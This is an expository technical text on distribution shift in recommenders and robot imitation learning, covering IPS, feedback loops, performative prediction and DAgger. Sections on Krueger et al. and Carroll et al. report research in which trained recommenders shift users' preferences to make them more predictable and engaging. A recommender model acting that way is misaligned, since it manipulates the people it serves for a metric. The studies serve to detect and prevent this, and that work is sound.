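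Replay has a drawback that these averages may not show. The old examples record old reactions, so they help when a product's appeal is unchanged and only its embedding is out of date. If tastes changed while the product was absent, replay trains the model on reactions that are no longer correct.

### Adjusting the weights of several predictors

A single model has one compromise between speed and stability. AdaMoE, which researchers at the Chinese online retailer JD.com developed, combines several predictors ("experts") and changes their weights as their recent accuracy changes. Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *On the Adaptation to Concept Drift for CTR Prediction*, describe the procedure. All experts receive the same internal representation of an impression, and each outputs a click probability. After the outcome is known, each expert's score is the probability it gave to that outcome,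 divided by the sum over all experts. The system averages these scores over a batch to obtain $\bar{w}$ and updates the weights by

$$w_t = \beta\,w_{t-1} + (1-\beta)\,\bar{w}$$

Suppose two experts have equal weights and predict click probabilities of 0.6 and 0.2. If the user clicks, their scores are 0.75 and 0.25. With $\beta = 0.5$, the value that worked best at JD.com, the new weights are 0.625 and 0.375. With a smaller $\beta$, the system reacts faster but its accuracy fluctuates more. The formula needs no gradient descent, so the weights can change immediately even though the experts train more slowly.

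AdaMoE with six experts reached an ROC-AUC of 0.7664 on 4.5 billion advertising impressions from one day, compared with 0.7643 for the best competing method and 0.7635 for a plain average of six experts. When the click pattern changed at 18:40 that day, the accuracy of all methods fell, but AdaMoE's fell 30% to 40% less. In a week-long live test in January 2022, AdaMoE raised the click-through rate by 1.8% over JD.com's existing model.

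It is less clear that the weighting rule produced these gains, because experts with similar predictions receive almost equal weights when clicks are rare. Suppose 2% of impressions lead to a click and two experts always predict 2% and 3%. The first expert scores 0.4 on impressions with a click and 0.5026 on the rest. Its average over all impressions is 0.5005, so its weight stays close to one half. The rule makes a substantial difference only if the experts disagree widely or clicks are much more common.

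### Stale items in an up-to-date model

A recently retrained model can still recommend outdated items. A report that a footballer may change clubs is of little use once the transfer is official, but a model that predicts clicks may keep recommending it because it was popular an hour ago. The predicted click rate falls only after enough users have seen the report and ignored it. Retraining more often shortens this delay but can't remove it, because the evidence comes from showing users the outdated item.

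Google addressed the problem in Discover, its personalised feed of web articles and videos, with two filters that remove items before the ranking model scores them. Bai and colleagues distinguish supersession, when a newer item makes an older one obsolete, from decay, when an item loses value just because time passes. For example, a guide to tonight's meteor shower decays by tomorrow even if nobody publishes a newer one.

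The supersession filter compares pairs of related items and predicts whether the newer one makes the older one stale. Google used a large language model to label 1.1 million pairs and trained a smaller model on them. On another 550 pairs, rated by people, the filter found 95% of the stale items, and 83.5% of the items it flagged were stale.

The decay filter predicts from an item's text, images and video how its visits will spread over time. Its target is the share of visits that occur within a period $\tau$ after publication:

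$$\text{PTR}_\tau = \frac{\text{visits within } \tau}{\text{visits within 30 days}}$$

The filter removes an item once the model predicts that, by its current age, the item has received at least 90% of its visits. If the model predicts that the meteor guide will receive 95% of its visits in the first day, the filter removes it after a day. It keeps a health article that is predicted to have received only 40% of its visits after two weeks. The prediction uses only the item's content, so the filter can remove an item before its clicks decline.

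Over two years with Google's filters in use, user reports of stale content in Discover fell by 54.9% compared with the period before. Reports of superseded items fell by 64.0% and reports of decayed ones by 34.4%. There was no control group, so other changes to Discover may have contributed.

Controlled experiments support a smaller effect. Raters examined items that gained or lost views when the filters were active. They found that 11.2% of the items that lost views were stale, compared with 4.3% of those that gained views. For a baseline that used age limits and falling engagement, the shares were almost equal, at 4.1% and 4.0%. In a two-month experiment, Google switched off both filters for some users. Users who kept the filters dismissed 0.16% fewer items and had 0.26% higher positive engagement.

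The filters miss items that lose value gradually, since the predicted share of visits may never reach 0.9. Many of the remaining reports are about something users have already seen, on Discover or elsewhere. Neither filter can catch these, because both give an item the same score for every user.

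## How a recommender shapes the data it learns from

Retraining on recent data keeps a recommender matched to its log, but the log is a skewed sample of users' preferences because it contains reactions only to items that the system showed or that users found themselves. Each model therefore affects the next one's training data, and it may also change what users like.

### Exposure bias

A recommender has to predict how users would react to every item it could show, but its log covers only the items the site showed them (their exposure), which earlier models ranked highly. This distortion of the log is called exposure bias. Users' own choices also distort the log, which is called selection bias. *Recommendations as Treatments* (Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of film sites, where people typically watch and rate films they like and rarely rate films they don't.

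Suppose a user would rate 50 of 100 films at 5 and the other 50 at 1, for a true average of 3. The user rates each liked film with probability 0.5 and each disliked film with probability 0.1, so the expected log contains 25 fives and 5 ones, which average 130/30, or 4.33. Collecting the same kind of log from a million such users would make this estimate very precise without moving it closer to 3.

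Exposure bias can also make the worse of two models look better. Schnabel and colleagues demonstrated this with ratings of 1,683 films by 944 users. They filled in the missing ratings by matrix factorization to get a complete table, then hid 95% of it. A four- or five-star rating was 64 times as likely to stay visible as a one-star rating. One set of predictions wrongly gave five stars to some one-star films, and another gave five stars to the same number of four-star films. The first set had about four times the mean absolute error of the second (0.102 against 0.026). On the visible ratings, however, its error appeared much smaller (0.011 against 0.173), because almost none of the one-star ratings were visible.

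Evaluation on logged data also favours models that resemble the one that collected it. If a site has mostly shown popular films, a new model that ranks popular films highly will match many more of the recorded clicks than one that finds good obscure films, because users had little chance to click on the obscure ones. *The Simpson's Paradox in the Offline Evaluation of Recommendation Systems* (2021) cites an experiment by Jadidinejad and colleagues, who used randomly shown items as a reference and found a strong correlation between the model that had collected the feedback and new models trained or tested on it.

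### Inverse propensity scoring

The log can still give the right average if engineers know how likely each reaction was to enter it. Let $\delta_{u,i}$ be the quantity of interest for user $u$ and item $i$, such as the rating itself or a model's squared error in predicting it. Let $O_{u,i}$ be 1 if the log contains the reaction and 0 if not. The propensity $P_{u,i}$ is the probability that $O_{u,i}=1$. With $U$ users and $I$ items, inverse propensity scoring (IPS) divides each observed value by its propensity:

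$$\hat{R}_{\text{IPS}} = \frac{1}{U\cdot I}\sum_{u,i}\frac{O_{u,i}}{P_{u,i}}\,\delta_{u,i}$$

Any single log depends on chance, but the average over all possible logs is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\hat{R}_{\text{IPS}}\big] = \frac{1}{U\cdot I}\sum_{u,i}\frac{\mathbb{E}[O_{u,i}]\,\delta_{u,i}}{P_{u,i}} = \frac{1}{U\cdot I}\sum_{u,i}\delta_{u,i}$$

The propensities cancel because $\mathbb{E}[O_{u,i}] = P_{u,i}$, which leaves the true average over all pairs. In the film example, each logged rating of 5 has a weight of 1/0.5 = 2, and each logged rating of 1 has a weight of 1/0.1 = 10. The weighted sum is 25 × 2 × 5 + 5 × 10 × 1 = 300, and dividing by 100 films gives 3. This method is a form of the importance weighting described earlier. *Going Beyond Popularity and Positivity Bias* (2024) combines it with matrix factorization by dividing the loss on each observed rating by that rating's propensity.

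A site knows the propensities if it chose what to show by a random rule of its own. If users chose, engineers have to estimate them. Schnabel and colleagues tried two methods. The first needs a small sample of ratings for randomly chosen items and applies Bayes' rule:

$$P(O=1\mid Y=r) = \frac{P(Y=r\mid O=1)\,P(O=1)}{P(Y=r)}$$

In the example, fives make up 25/30 of the log, the user rates 30% of all films, and the random sample would show that half of all films deserve a five. The formula gives (25/30) × 0.3/0.5 = 0.5, the correct propensity. The second method uses logistic regression to predict, from features of the user and item, whether a rating exists. It needs no random sample, but it assumes that the features account for any connection between liking an item and rating it.

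The researchers tested both methods against ratings of random items. In a Yahoo data set, 15,400 users had rated songs of their own choice, and 5,400 of them had also rated ten random songs each. On the random songs, matrix factorization had a mean squared error of 1.891 without weights and 0.989 with them. For the second data set, 290 online workers shopped for a coat in a simulated store, then each rated 24 coats they had looked at and 16 random ones. Weighting reduced the error only from 1.202 to 1.093 on this data set. The gain may have been smaller because the coat propensities came from the logistic regression, while the Yahoo propensities used 5% of the random ratings.

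### Small and inaccurate propensities

IPS is right on average, but its estimate from a single log can be far off. In the film example, the estimate has a standard deviation of 0.41. If the user rated disliked films with probability 0.01 instead of 0.1, the standard deviation would be 0.79. About 60% of logs would then contain no disliked films. Each disliked film that did appear would have a weight of 100 and raise the estimate by one point.

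Self-normalised IPS often reduces this variation by dividing by the sum of the weights instead of the number of pairs. Suppose that, with the original propensities, the log happens to contain 30 fives instead of 25. Ordinary IPS gives 350/100 = 3.5. The weights add up to 110, so the self-normalised estimate is 350/110, or 3.18. The method has a small bias, which Schnabel and colleagues found negligible in their tests.

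Clipping sets a minimum propensity, and so a maximum weight. With a minimum of 0.05, a disliked film with a true propensity of 0.01 gets a weight of 20 instead of 100. The standard deviation falls from 0.79 to 0.38, but the estimate becomes biased, averaging 2.6 instead of 3. The root mean squared error, which combines variation and bias, falls from 0.79 to 0.55, so clipping helps here. It would not help with a much larger log, because more data would reduce the variation but not the bias.

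Inaccurate propensities also cause bias. If the true propensity of disliked films is 0.1, IPS gives an average of 2.75 when engineers estimate it at 0.2, and 3.5 when they estimate it at 0.05. Halving the propensity causes twice as much error as doubling it and increases the variance. Schnabel and colleagues conclude that overestimating small propensities can help. In their simulation, IPS with estimated propensities was never less accurate than the unweighted average, even when they estimated the propensities from very few random ratings.

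Doubly robust estimation adds a second model that guesses the value for every pair, observed or not. The observed values then correct these guesses:

$$\hat{R}_{\text{DR}} = \frac{1}{U\cdot I}\sum_{u,i}\left(\hat{\delta}_{u,i} + \frac{O_{u,i}\,(\delta_{u,i}-\hat{\delta}_{u,i})}{\hat{P}_{u,i}}\right)$$

Here $\hat{\delta}_{u,i}$ is the guess and $\hat{P}_{u,i}$ is the estimated propensity. Suppose the second model guesses 4.8 for the liked films and 1.4 for the disliked ones, an average of 3.1. The 25 logged ratings of 5 contribute 25 × 0.2/0.5 = 10 to the correction, and the five logged ratings of 1 contribute 5 × (−0.4)/0.1 = −20. Dividing the total of −10 by 100 films gives a correction of −0.1, which lowers the estimate to 3. The estimate's standard deviation is 0.09, compared with 0.41 for IPS, because the weights multiply only the errors of the guesses.

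If the estimated propensity of disliked films is 0.2 instead of 0.1, the corrections cancel and the estimate is 3.1, while IPS gives 2.75. For each pair, the expected error is $(1-P/\hat{P})(\hat{\delta}-\delta)$, so it is zero if either the propensity or the guess is correct. In practice both are usually somewhat wrong. *Doubly Calibrated Estimator for Recommendation on Data Missing Not At Random* (Kweon, 2024) argues that existing methods estimate both with crude models whose outputs don't match the true frequencies, and calibrates the two models to correct this. *StableDR* (Li, Zheng and Wu, 2022) shows that the bias and variance of doubly robust methods have no upper limit as propensities approach zero, and modifies the method to keep both bounded.

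None of these methods can recover information about items that users had no chance to see. A ranking model that always shows its top 16 products gives every other product a propensity of zero. Randomised exposure fixes this but produces some poor recommendations. If a shop fills one place in each list with a product drawn at random from 10,000, every product has a known propensity of at least 1 in 10,000. IPS is then valid, but a product that appears only in the random place has a weight of 10,000, so precise estimates require many lists. Drawing from 100 plausible products limits the weights to 100 but provides no information about the other 9,900.

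### Feedback over repeated retraining

Exposure bias can build up when engineers retrain a model on a log that its earlier versions helped produce. Suppose two films are equally good, but one happens to get a few more clicks in the first week. The model ranks that film higher, so more people see it and click on it, and the next version ranks it higher still.

*How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt, 2017) simulated this loop with 100 users whose tastes never changed. At each step, ten new items arrived and each user chose one item. Users knew most of an item's value to them in advance. They multiplied this known value by $n^{-0.8}$, where $n$ is the item's rank in the list, and chose the item with the highest result. An item in tenth place therefore needed 6.3 times the known value of the top item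 to be chosen over it.

The researchers compared four common kinds of recommender, including matrix factorization and a popularity ranking, with random recommendations and with ideal ones based on users' true tastes. To measure how similar users' behaviour became, they paired each user with the most similar other user and divided the number of items both had chosen by the number at least one had chosen. Two users with ten items each and four in common would score 4/16, or 0.25. Some overlap is desirable because similar people like similar things, so they subtracted the overlap under ideal recommendations.

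When they trained each recommender only once, the overlap rose slightly above the ideal level and then returned to it. When they retrained at every one of 90 steps, the overlap kept rising for all the recommenders except the random one, with no corresponding benefit to users. Users who benefited least from their choices generally had the most excess overlap with their nearest neighbour. In a preliminary test, weighting the data to correct for the recommender's influence reduced the overlap and increased users' benefit.

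Whether the loop narrows consumption depends on what one measures. *Filter Bubble or Homogenization?* (2024) distinguishes the variety within one user's consumption from the differences between users. If a shop's customers each start buying from five categories instead of two, but all choose the same five, individual variety rises while differences between customers shrink. *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (2025) found that in simulated online retail, the more often customers followed recommendations, the more varied their own purchases became, while variety across all customers fell sharply. Only one recommender, a neural model that was also the most accurate in the test, kept overall variety near its original level.

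*The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026) also followed consumption over time. With the share of recommendations that users accepted held constant, individual users' consumption became less varied as the loop continued, for every recommender and data set tested. The two results are compatible because the first compares customers who follow more recommendations with those who follow fewer, while the second compares earlier and later rounds of the same loop.

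### Evidence from real platforms

Companies rarely release the data needed to study feedback loops over long periods, so most evidence from real platforms comes from shorter experiments on the effects of recommendations. The results of the retail simulation match those of randomised experiments at an online retailer, which Lee and Hosanagar published in 2018. Recommendations based on the behaviour of similar customers increased the variety of products that individuals bought but reduced the variety bought across all customers.

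*A survey on the impacts of recommender systems* (2024) describes other field experiments with mixed results. One compared customers who saw no recommendations with three groups who saw different kinds. A list of recently viewed products reduced the variety of total sales but had no effect on the variety of individual customers' purchases. In another experiment, the furniture retailer Wayfair showed its personalised recommendations to 95% of customers and popular products to the other 5%. The first group searched more, clicked more and were more likely to buy. These experiments measure the effect of a particular recommender, which may include some feedback through retraining, but they don't measure that feedback separately.

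*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) offers more direct evidence. In a large randomised field experiment, a platform ran a temporary content-moderation campaign to promote social good. The campaign changed users' behaviour, the recommender learned from it, and the platform remained more engaging after the campaign ended. Persuasion or novelty could also have caused the lasting increase. The researchers attribute it to the recommender because the mix of categories in users' feeds had shifted, and the pattern of conversion rates and the differences between users fit this explanation better. An experiment that measured only the immediate response would have missed the effect.

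### Stable and optimal models

Exposure bias affects which reactions the log contains, but a recommendation can also change the reaction itself. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is supposed to predict. For example, a bank that predicts a high risk of default may charge the borrower more interest, which makes default more likely. Let $\theta$ be the model's parameters and $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ the distribution of data that results from deploying it. The performative risk is the model's expected loss on the data it causes:

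$$\text{PR}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{z\sim\mathcal{D}(\theta)}\,\ell(z;\theta)$$

An optimal model has the lowest performative risk. A model is stable if, on the data it produces, no other model has a lower loss, so retraining on those data leaves it unchanged. Optimal and stable models are generally different, for example when predicting the flip of a coin whose bias depends on the prediction.

The same calculation applies to a video site with two equally common kinds of video, A and B. A model with a single parameter predicts a click probability of $0.5+\theta$ for A and $0.5-\theta$ for B. The true probabilities are 0.7 and 0.3 without recommendations, but the site shows higher-scoring videos in better positions, which changes the probabilities to $0.7+0.2\theta$ and $0.3-0.2\theta$.

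| Model | $\theta$ | Predicted clicks on A | Actual clicks on A | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on data without recommendations | 0.20 | 70% | 74% | 0.194 |
| Stable | 0.25 | 75% | 75% | 0.188 |
| Optimal | 0.33 | 83% | 77% | 0.183 |

The stable model's predictions are correct. The optimal model's scores are exaggerated, but its error is still lower because those scores push click probabilities further from 50%, which makes clicks easier to predict. Minimising performative risk can therefore mean changing users' behaviour to make it more predictable.

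Repeated retraining leads to the stable model in this example. The first model has $\theta = 0.20$, and retraining on the resulting data gives 0.24, then 0.248, approaching 0.25. Perdomo and colleagues proved that this happens under three conditions:

- The loss is $\gamma$-strongly convex, so as a function of $\theta$ it curves upwards everywhere by at least $\gamma$.
- The loss is $\beta$-jointly smooth, so its gradient changes by at most $\beta$ times any change in $\theta$ or in the data.
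- The data are $\varepsilon$-sensitive, so a change in $\theta$ moves the distribution $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ by at most $\varepsilon$ times as much. The measure of movement is the earth mover's distance, the least average distance over which one must shift probability to turn one distribution into another.

If $\varepsilon < \gamma/\beta$, there is exactly one stable model $\theta_{\text{PS}}$, and retraining converges to it. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) gives the rate as

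$$\lVert\theta_t-\theta_{\text{PS}}\rVert \le \left(\frac{\varepsilon\beta}{\gamma}\right)^t\lVert\theta_0-\theta_{\text{PS}}\rVert$$

The proof shows that if two different models are each retrained on the data they produce, the distance between them afterward is at most $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$ times the distance before. Strong convexity limits how far the best model can move when the data change, and sensitivity and smoothness limit how much changing the model alters the gradient. If $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$ is below 1, repeated retraining converges to a single point.

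When predictions change the data too much, retraining can alternate between the same predictions forever. Suppose a navigation app predicts the probability that a road will be congested. Drivers avoid the road if the predicted probability is 0.5 or more and congest it otherwise, so no prediction is stable. If the app predicts 1, the road stays clear and the retrained model predicts 0. Drivers then return and congest the road, so the next model predicts 1 again.

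Retraining can converge to a bad model. Perdomo and colleagues proved that stable and optimal models are at most $2L\varepsilon/\gamma$ apart, where $L$ limits how fast the loss changes with the data, so they are close if the model has little influence on its data. With more influence, the stable model can be the worst choice. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) constructs a problem in which the only stable model has the highest performative risk whenever $\varepsilon > \gamma/(2\beta)$, yet retraining still converges to it as long as $\varepsilon < \gamma/\beta$.

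The theorem doesn't cover neural recommenders because their loss isn't strongly convex in the parameters. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) notes earlier examples in which retraining diverges when the loss is convex but not strongly convex. The framework also assumes that a given model produces the same data no matter when engineers deploy it, which poorly describes users whose tastes depend on what they have already watched.

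### Training that rewards changes in users

A recommender can become more accurate by predicting users better or by changing them so that they are easier to predict. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) examines which training methods lead a system to change its users in this way. Ordinary supervised training adjusts the model to lower its loss on the current data and does not account for how the model's outputs affect later data. Other methods select models by their results over a longer period, and may therefore favour models that change their users.

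The researchers tested this with population-based training, which trains many copies of a model in parallel. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth and randomly changes settings such as the learning rate. In one small test, a model had to predict two random numbers that averaged zero. The best guess for both was zero, but guessing above 0.5 for one of them made the other easier to predict at the next step. Models trained the ordinary way almost never guessed above 0.5 for that number, but those from population-based training often did, especially with large populations and short intervals.

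Training on immediate rewards alone isn't always enough to prevent such behaviour. In a second test, cooperating lowered an agent's reward by 0.5 in the current round and raised it by 1 in the next. An agent that maximises only its current reward should never cooperate. Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the reward of each action, was set to ignore future rewards but still cooperated 80 to 90% of the time in three of five runs. It rarely changed its behaviour, so most cooperative rounds followed other cooperative rounds. Its estimate of the reward for cooperating therefore included the gain from having cooperated in the previous round.

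Krueger and colleagues then simulated a news site. At each step, a user arrived and the recommender chose a type of article for the top position. Showing an article increased that type of user's interest in its topic, which is a concept shift. Users became more likely to return if they liked the top article and less likely if they didn't, which is a covariate shift. The researchers ran 20 trials with ordinary training and 20 with population-based training, which trained 20 recommenders and selected among them for accuracy every ten steps. Population-based training reached high accuracy sooner, but it also changed users' interests and the mix of users faster. After a few hundred steps, usually only one type of user was left. At the same accuracy, recommenders from population-based training had caused more change than those from ordinary training if accuracy was above 60%, and less if it was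 below.

One proposed remedy, context swapping, moves each model to a different copy of the simulated world at every step, so that any change a model causes benefits a different model. This almost eliminated the behaviour in the small tests but didn't work well on the simulated news site. The simulation shows that selection can favour models that change their users, but not how strong the effect is on a real site, because the researchers wrote the rules by which users changed. Companies that choose between model versions using weeks of live engagement data apply a similar selection, though with far fewer rounds.

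### Estimating preference shifts before deployment

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) proposes a way to predict how a recommender would change users' tastes before it is released. A network estimates a user's current preferences from the lists they were shown and the items they chose. An assumed choice rule converts these preferences into a probability of choosing each item on the next list, and the network is trained to give higher probability to the items users actually chose. To test a new recommender, the researchers have it produce a list, draw a choice from the model, add both to the user's history and repeat.

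The researchers judge the predicted change against two standards, the user's initial preferences and the preferences the user would develop if recommendations were random. They calculate how much value the user's chosen items would have under each set of preferences. A low value means that the recommender has led the user to items that those preferences would not favour.

In the experiment, simulated users' preferences drifted towards whatever the recommendations made convenient. Some preferences also made users' choices more predictable, which created an incentive for recommenders to encourage them. The table compares a myopic recommender, which maximised only immediate engagement, with two that used reinforcement learning to maximise engagement over time. One of those two was also rewarded for value under the two comparison preferences.

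| Recommender | Engagement | Value under initial preferences | Value under preferences with random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term with penalty for shifts | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-term recommender increased engagement by shifting users' preferences so that they would choose items they had not valued before. The myopic recommender shifted preferences in the same direction, but less far. The penalty largely prevented the shift, but engagement was 30% lower than with the unpenalised version.

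These recommenders trained directly on the simulated users, which would be risky with real people. Training the penalised version on the learned user model instead gave similar results, with 5.48 for engagement and 5.61 and 4.43 for the other two measures. The learned model's predictions were less reliable for the unpenalised version trained the same way. It predicted a total of 7.17 over the three measures, when the true total was 3.36, but it still ranked the penalised version higher.

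Both the users and the choice rule were artificial, and Carroll and colleagues designed the setting so that a recommender would benefit from manipulating users. Real preferences may change in more complicated ways, and researchers can't check their estimates against the true values. It's also debatable whether random recommendations show how tastes would develop naturally. A penalty based on them could make a recommender less likely to introduce someone to music they would be glad to discover.

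### Tests of attitude change in real users

Experiments with real people have tested whether recommendations change attitudes, but not whether these methods detect or prevent such changes. In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) ran four experiments with nearly 9,000 participants on a site that imitated YouTube. They altered the recommendations to create filter bubbles, in which people see mostly one side of an issue, and "rabbit holes", which lead to increasingly extreme videos. More partisan recommendations did not detectably polarise participants' attitudes.

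Participants watched for an average of 23 minutes before answering questions about their views, according to the University of Pennsylvania's *Naturalistic experiments on YouTube*. An earlier version of the study, *Algorithmic recommendations have limited effects on polarization* (2023), notes that academic experiments can detect only effects above a certain size. The results are evidence against large, immediate changes in political attitudes. They do not show whether smaller changes accumulate over months of use, or whether tastes in entertainment and shopping shift more easily than political views.

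## How small errors carry a robot into unfamiliar states

A robot policy changes its own inputs much faster than a recommender does. A recommender's influence on its log builds up over days of retraining, but every movement of a robot's arm changes the next camera image. A policy with fixed parameters can therefore cause a distribution shift within a single rollout.

Behaviour cloning means training a policy by ordinary supervised learning to predict an operator's recorded commands. Bagnell (2015), in *An Invitation to Imitation*, traces the approach to Pomerleau's work of 1989, in which a small neural network steered a vehicle from coarse camera images. He illustrates its main weakness with a racing game in which a linear model learns to steer from screenshots of a person's driving, but soon drives off the road. The usual explanations don't apply, because a linear model is adequate for the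 task, its error on held-out images is close to its training error, and even a very large training set doesn't fix the problem.

The failure begins with a slightly wrong steering command, which moves the car away from the centre of the road. The view from there differs from most training images, so the next command is more likely to be wrong, and the car moves further out. The human driver rarely went near the edge, so the training data contain almost no examples of steering back. Extra laps by the same driver mostly add views from the centre. Views from the edge are far more common when the policy drives than in the training data, which is a covariate shift.

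### A cost that grows with the square of the horizon

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, bounded the damage. Let the horizon $T$ be the number of steps in the task, and let each step cost between 0 and 1. If a policy $\pi$ disagrees with the expert $\pi^*$ on an average share $\epsilon$ of the states that the expert visits, its total expected cost $J$ satisfies

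$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\epsilon$$

This follows from comparing the policy with the expert when both start in the same state and face the same chance events. They visit the same states until the policy first chooses a different action. The probabilities of disagreement at the $T$ steps average $\epsilon$, so they add up to $T\epsilon$, and the probability that the two have separated by any given step is at most $T\epsilon$. After separating, the policy may incur the maximum cost of 1 at every step. The expected extra cost is therefore at most $T\epsilon$ per step, or $T^2\epsilon$ in total.

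For an error rate of 0.001 and 100 steps, the bound is 10. Suppose a policy has a 0.001 chance of making its first error at each step and never recovers from it. The expected number of steps it spends in error is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{100}\left(1-0.999^{t}\right) \approx 4.9$$

A policy that makes errors at the same rate but recovers at once spends, on average, only 100 × 0.001 = 0.1 steps in error. The two policies have the same error rate on held-back demonstrations, so that test doesn't show which one recovers. Doubling the task to 200 steps raises the average number of steps in error to 18.8 for the policy that never recovers and 0.2 for the one that recovers at once.

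Some policies reach the bound of 10 exactly. Suppose a policy errs with probability 0.1 at the first step and never errs in the states the expert visits later. Its average error rate over the expert's 100 steps is 0.001. But the tenth of its own rollouts that begin with an error may stay in error for all 100 steps, which gives an average of 10 errors per rollout.

Recovery matters because it limits how much one wrong action can cost. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, define $u$ as the most that a wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the policy's error rate is $\epsilon$ on the states that it visits itself, then

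$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + uT\epsilon$$

The proof compares rollouts in which the policy acts for the first $t$ steps and the expert does the rest. Extending the policy's part by one step adds at most $u$ if the policy's action at that step differs from the expert's, and nothing otherwise. Summing over all the steps gives a bound of $uT\epsilon$. If the expert can return to a normal state within a few steps, $u$ is small and the bound grows only in proportion to the horizon. If an error is irreversible, like dropping a glass, $u$ can be as large as $T$, and the bound is quadratic again.

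### Labelling the learner's own states with DAgger

The second bound requires a low error rate in the states the policy itself reaches, and ordinary demonstrations do not provide the correct actions for those states. One way to obtain these actions is to train a separate policy for each step. The first policy learns the expert's first action. It then acts for one step before the expert takes over, and the expert's next action is used to train the second policy. Later policies are trained the same way. Each policy trains on the kind of state it will encounter in use, but a task of 1,000 steps needs 1,000 policies.

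DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation", trains one policy for all steps:

1. The expert performs the task, and engineers train a first policy on the recording.
2. The current policy performs the task while a computer records the states it visits.
3. The expert labels each of these states with the action they would have taken. The computer stores the labels but doesn't execute them.
4. Engineers add the labelled states to all earlier data and train a new policy on the whole set.
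5. They repeat steps 2 to 4 and keep the policy that performs best in validation.

The first policies may make so many mistakes that they reach states a better policy would never visit. Engineers can therefore let the expert control the system for a randomly chosen share $\beta_i$ of the steps in iteration $i$, and reduce this share in later iterations.

Ross and colleagues proved that after roughly $T$ iterations, or $uT$ if one error has lasting costs, at least one of the policies satisfies

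$$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + uT\epsilon_N + O(1)$$

Here $\epsilon_N$ is the average loss of the best single policy on the states from all $N$ iterations, and $O(1)$ is a constant that doesn't grow with the horizon. The proof treats each iteration as a round of a game in which the learner must choose a policy before seeing the new states. Retraining on all past data is a "no-regret" strategy, meaning its average loss approaches that of the best fixed policy in hindsight. The policies therefore do well on average on the states they visit, and at least one does as well as the average.

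This result assumes a strongly convex loss, which neural networks don't have, although Bagnell reports that the method works remarkably well without it. The result also doesn't guarantee that $\epsilon_N$ is small, because labelled states from many different policies may be too varied for any one policy to handle.

Ross and colleagues used DAgger to train a linear controller for the racing game Super Tux Kart, with one lap of data (about 1,000 examples) per iteration. After 15 iterations, the controller never fell off the track. Behaviour cloning averaged three to four falls per lap, according to Bagnell, and did not improve with more laps of expert data.

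A second experiment used Super Mario Bros., with stages about 4,200 to 4,300 units long. DAgger's policies travelled about 3,000 units on average and clearly outperformed behaviour cloning. The cloned policy often got stuck against obstacles because the expert always jumped well before reaching them, so the demonstrations didn't show how to get free. DAgger's early policies got stuck too, but this produced the labelled examples that later policies needed to learn how to get free.

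The method also worked outside games. Bagnell describes a small aircraft that learned to fly between trees almost as well as a human pilot. But it sometimes dodged a tree, lost sight of it, and then hit it sideways while avoiding the next one. The policy had no memory of trees outside its view, so labels for individual images could not fully fix this.

### Reducing the burden on the expert

DAgger requires much more from the expert than a set of demonstrations. In Super Tux Kart, the controller chose an action five times a second, so labelling 20 laps of 1,000 examples each takes more than an hour of continuous work. The expert also has to give steering commands that have no effect on the car, which is unnatural. In the Mario experiment, the expert was a planning program with access to the game's internal state. A physical robot may not have such a program, and its early policies can cause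 damage while they visit the states that need labels.

Some variants let a human take over only when needed. In HG-DAgger, which Kelly and colleagues introduced in 2019, a person watches the policy act, takes control when it gets into trouble and hands control back once the system has recovered. The method adds only the states and commands from these interventions to the training data. The person gives fewer labels, and does so while controlling the system normally. However, the person does not label the moments just before an intervention, when the mistake began. Other variants use a runtime monitor to decide when to ask for help.

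Adding noise to the demonstrations can provide examples of recovery before any policy has been trained. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) analyses a version in which a computer adds a small random disturbance to each of the expert's commands before execution. The expert then has to correct the resulting deviation. The training data contain the intended commands without the noise, so the policy learns the corrections but not the disturbances.

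Zhang and colleagues add noise to only some of the demonstrations. A policy trained only on noisy demonstrations can have a lasting error even if it fits them perfectly, because the noise shifts the average path. On a simulated running robot, large enough noise improved performance about as much as DAgger-like methods did. On a simulated humanoid, adding noise was more reliable than DAgger, whose poor early policies visited less useful states.

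### When a longer task does not increase the error

The quadratic bound holds the error rate per step fixed as the task gets longer. In practice, engineers have a fixed number of demonstrations, and longer demonstrations contain more examples. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, show that these extra examples can remove the penalty for longer tasks.

A simplified version of the argument considers a finite set $\Pi$ of deterministic policies, one of which is the expert's. Suppose a wrong policy would depart from the expert's actions somewhere in a share $p$ of demonstrations. The probability that it matches all of $n$ demonstrations is $(1-p)^n$, which is at most $e^{-pn}$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every policy that matches all the data therefore has

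$$p \le \frac{\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

With 1,000 candidate policies, 1,000 demonstrations and $\delta = 0.05$, $p$ is at most about 1%. The formula doesn't include the number of steps, so a policy chosen this way completes at least about 99% of rollouts exactly as the expert would, whether they last 100 steps or 10,000.

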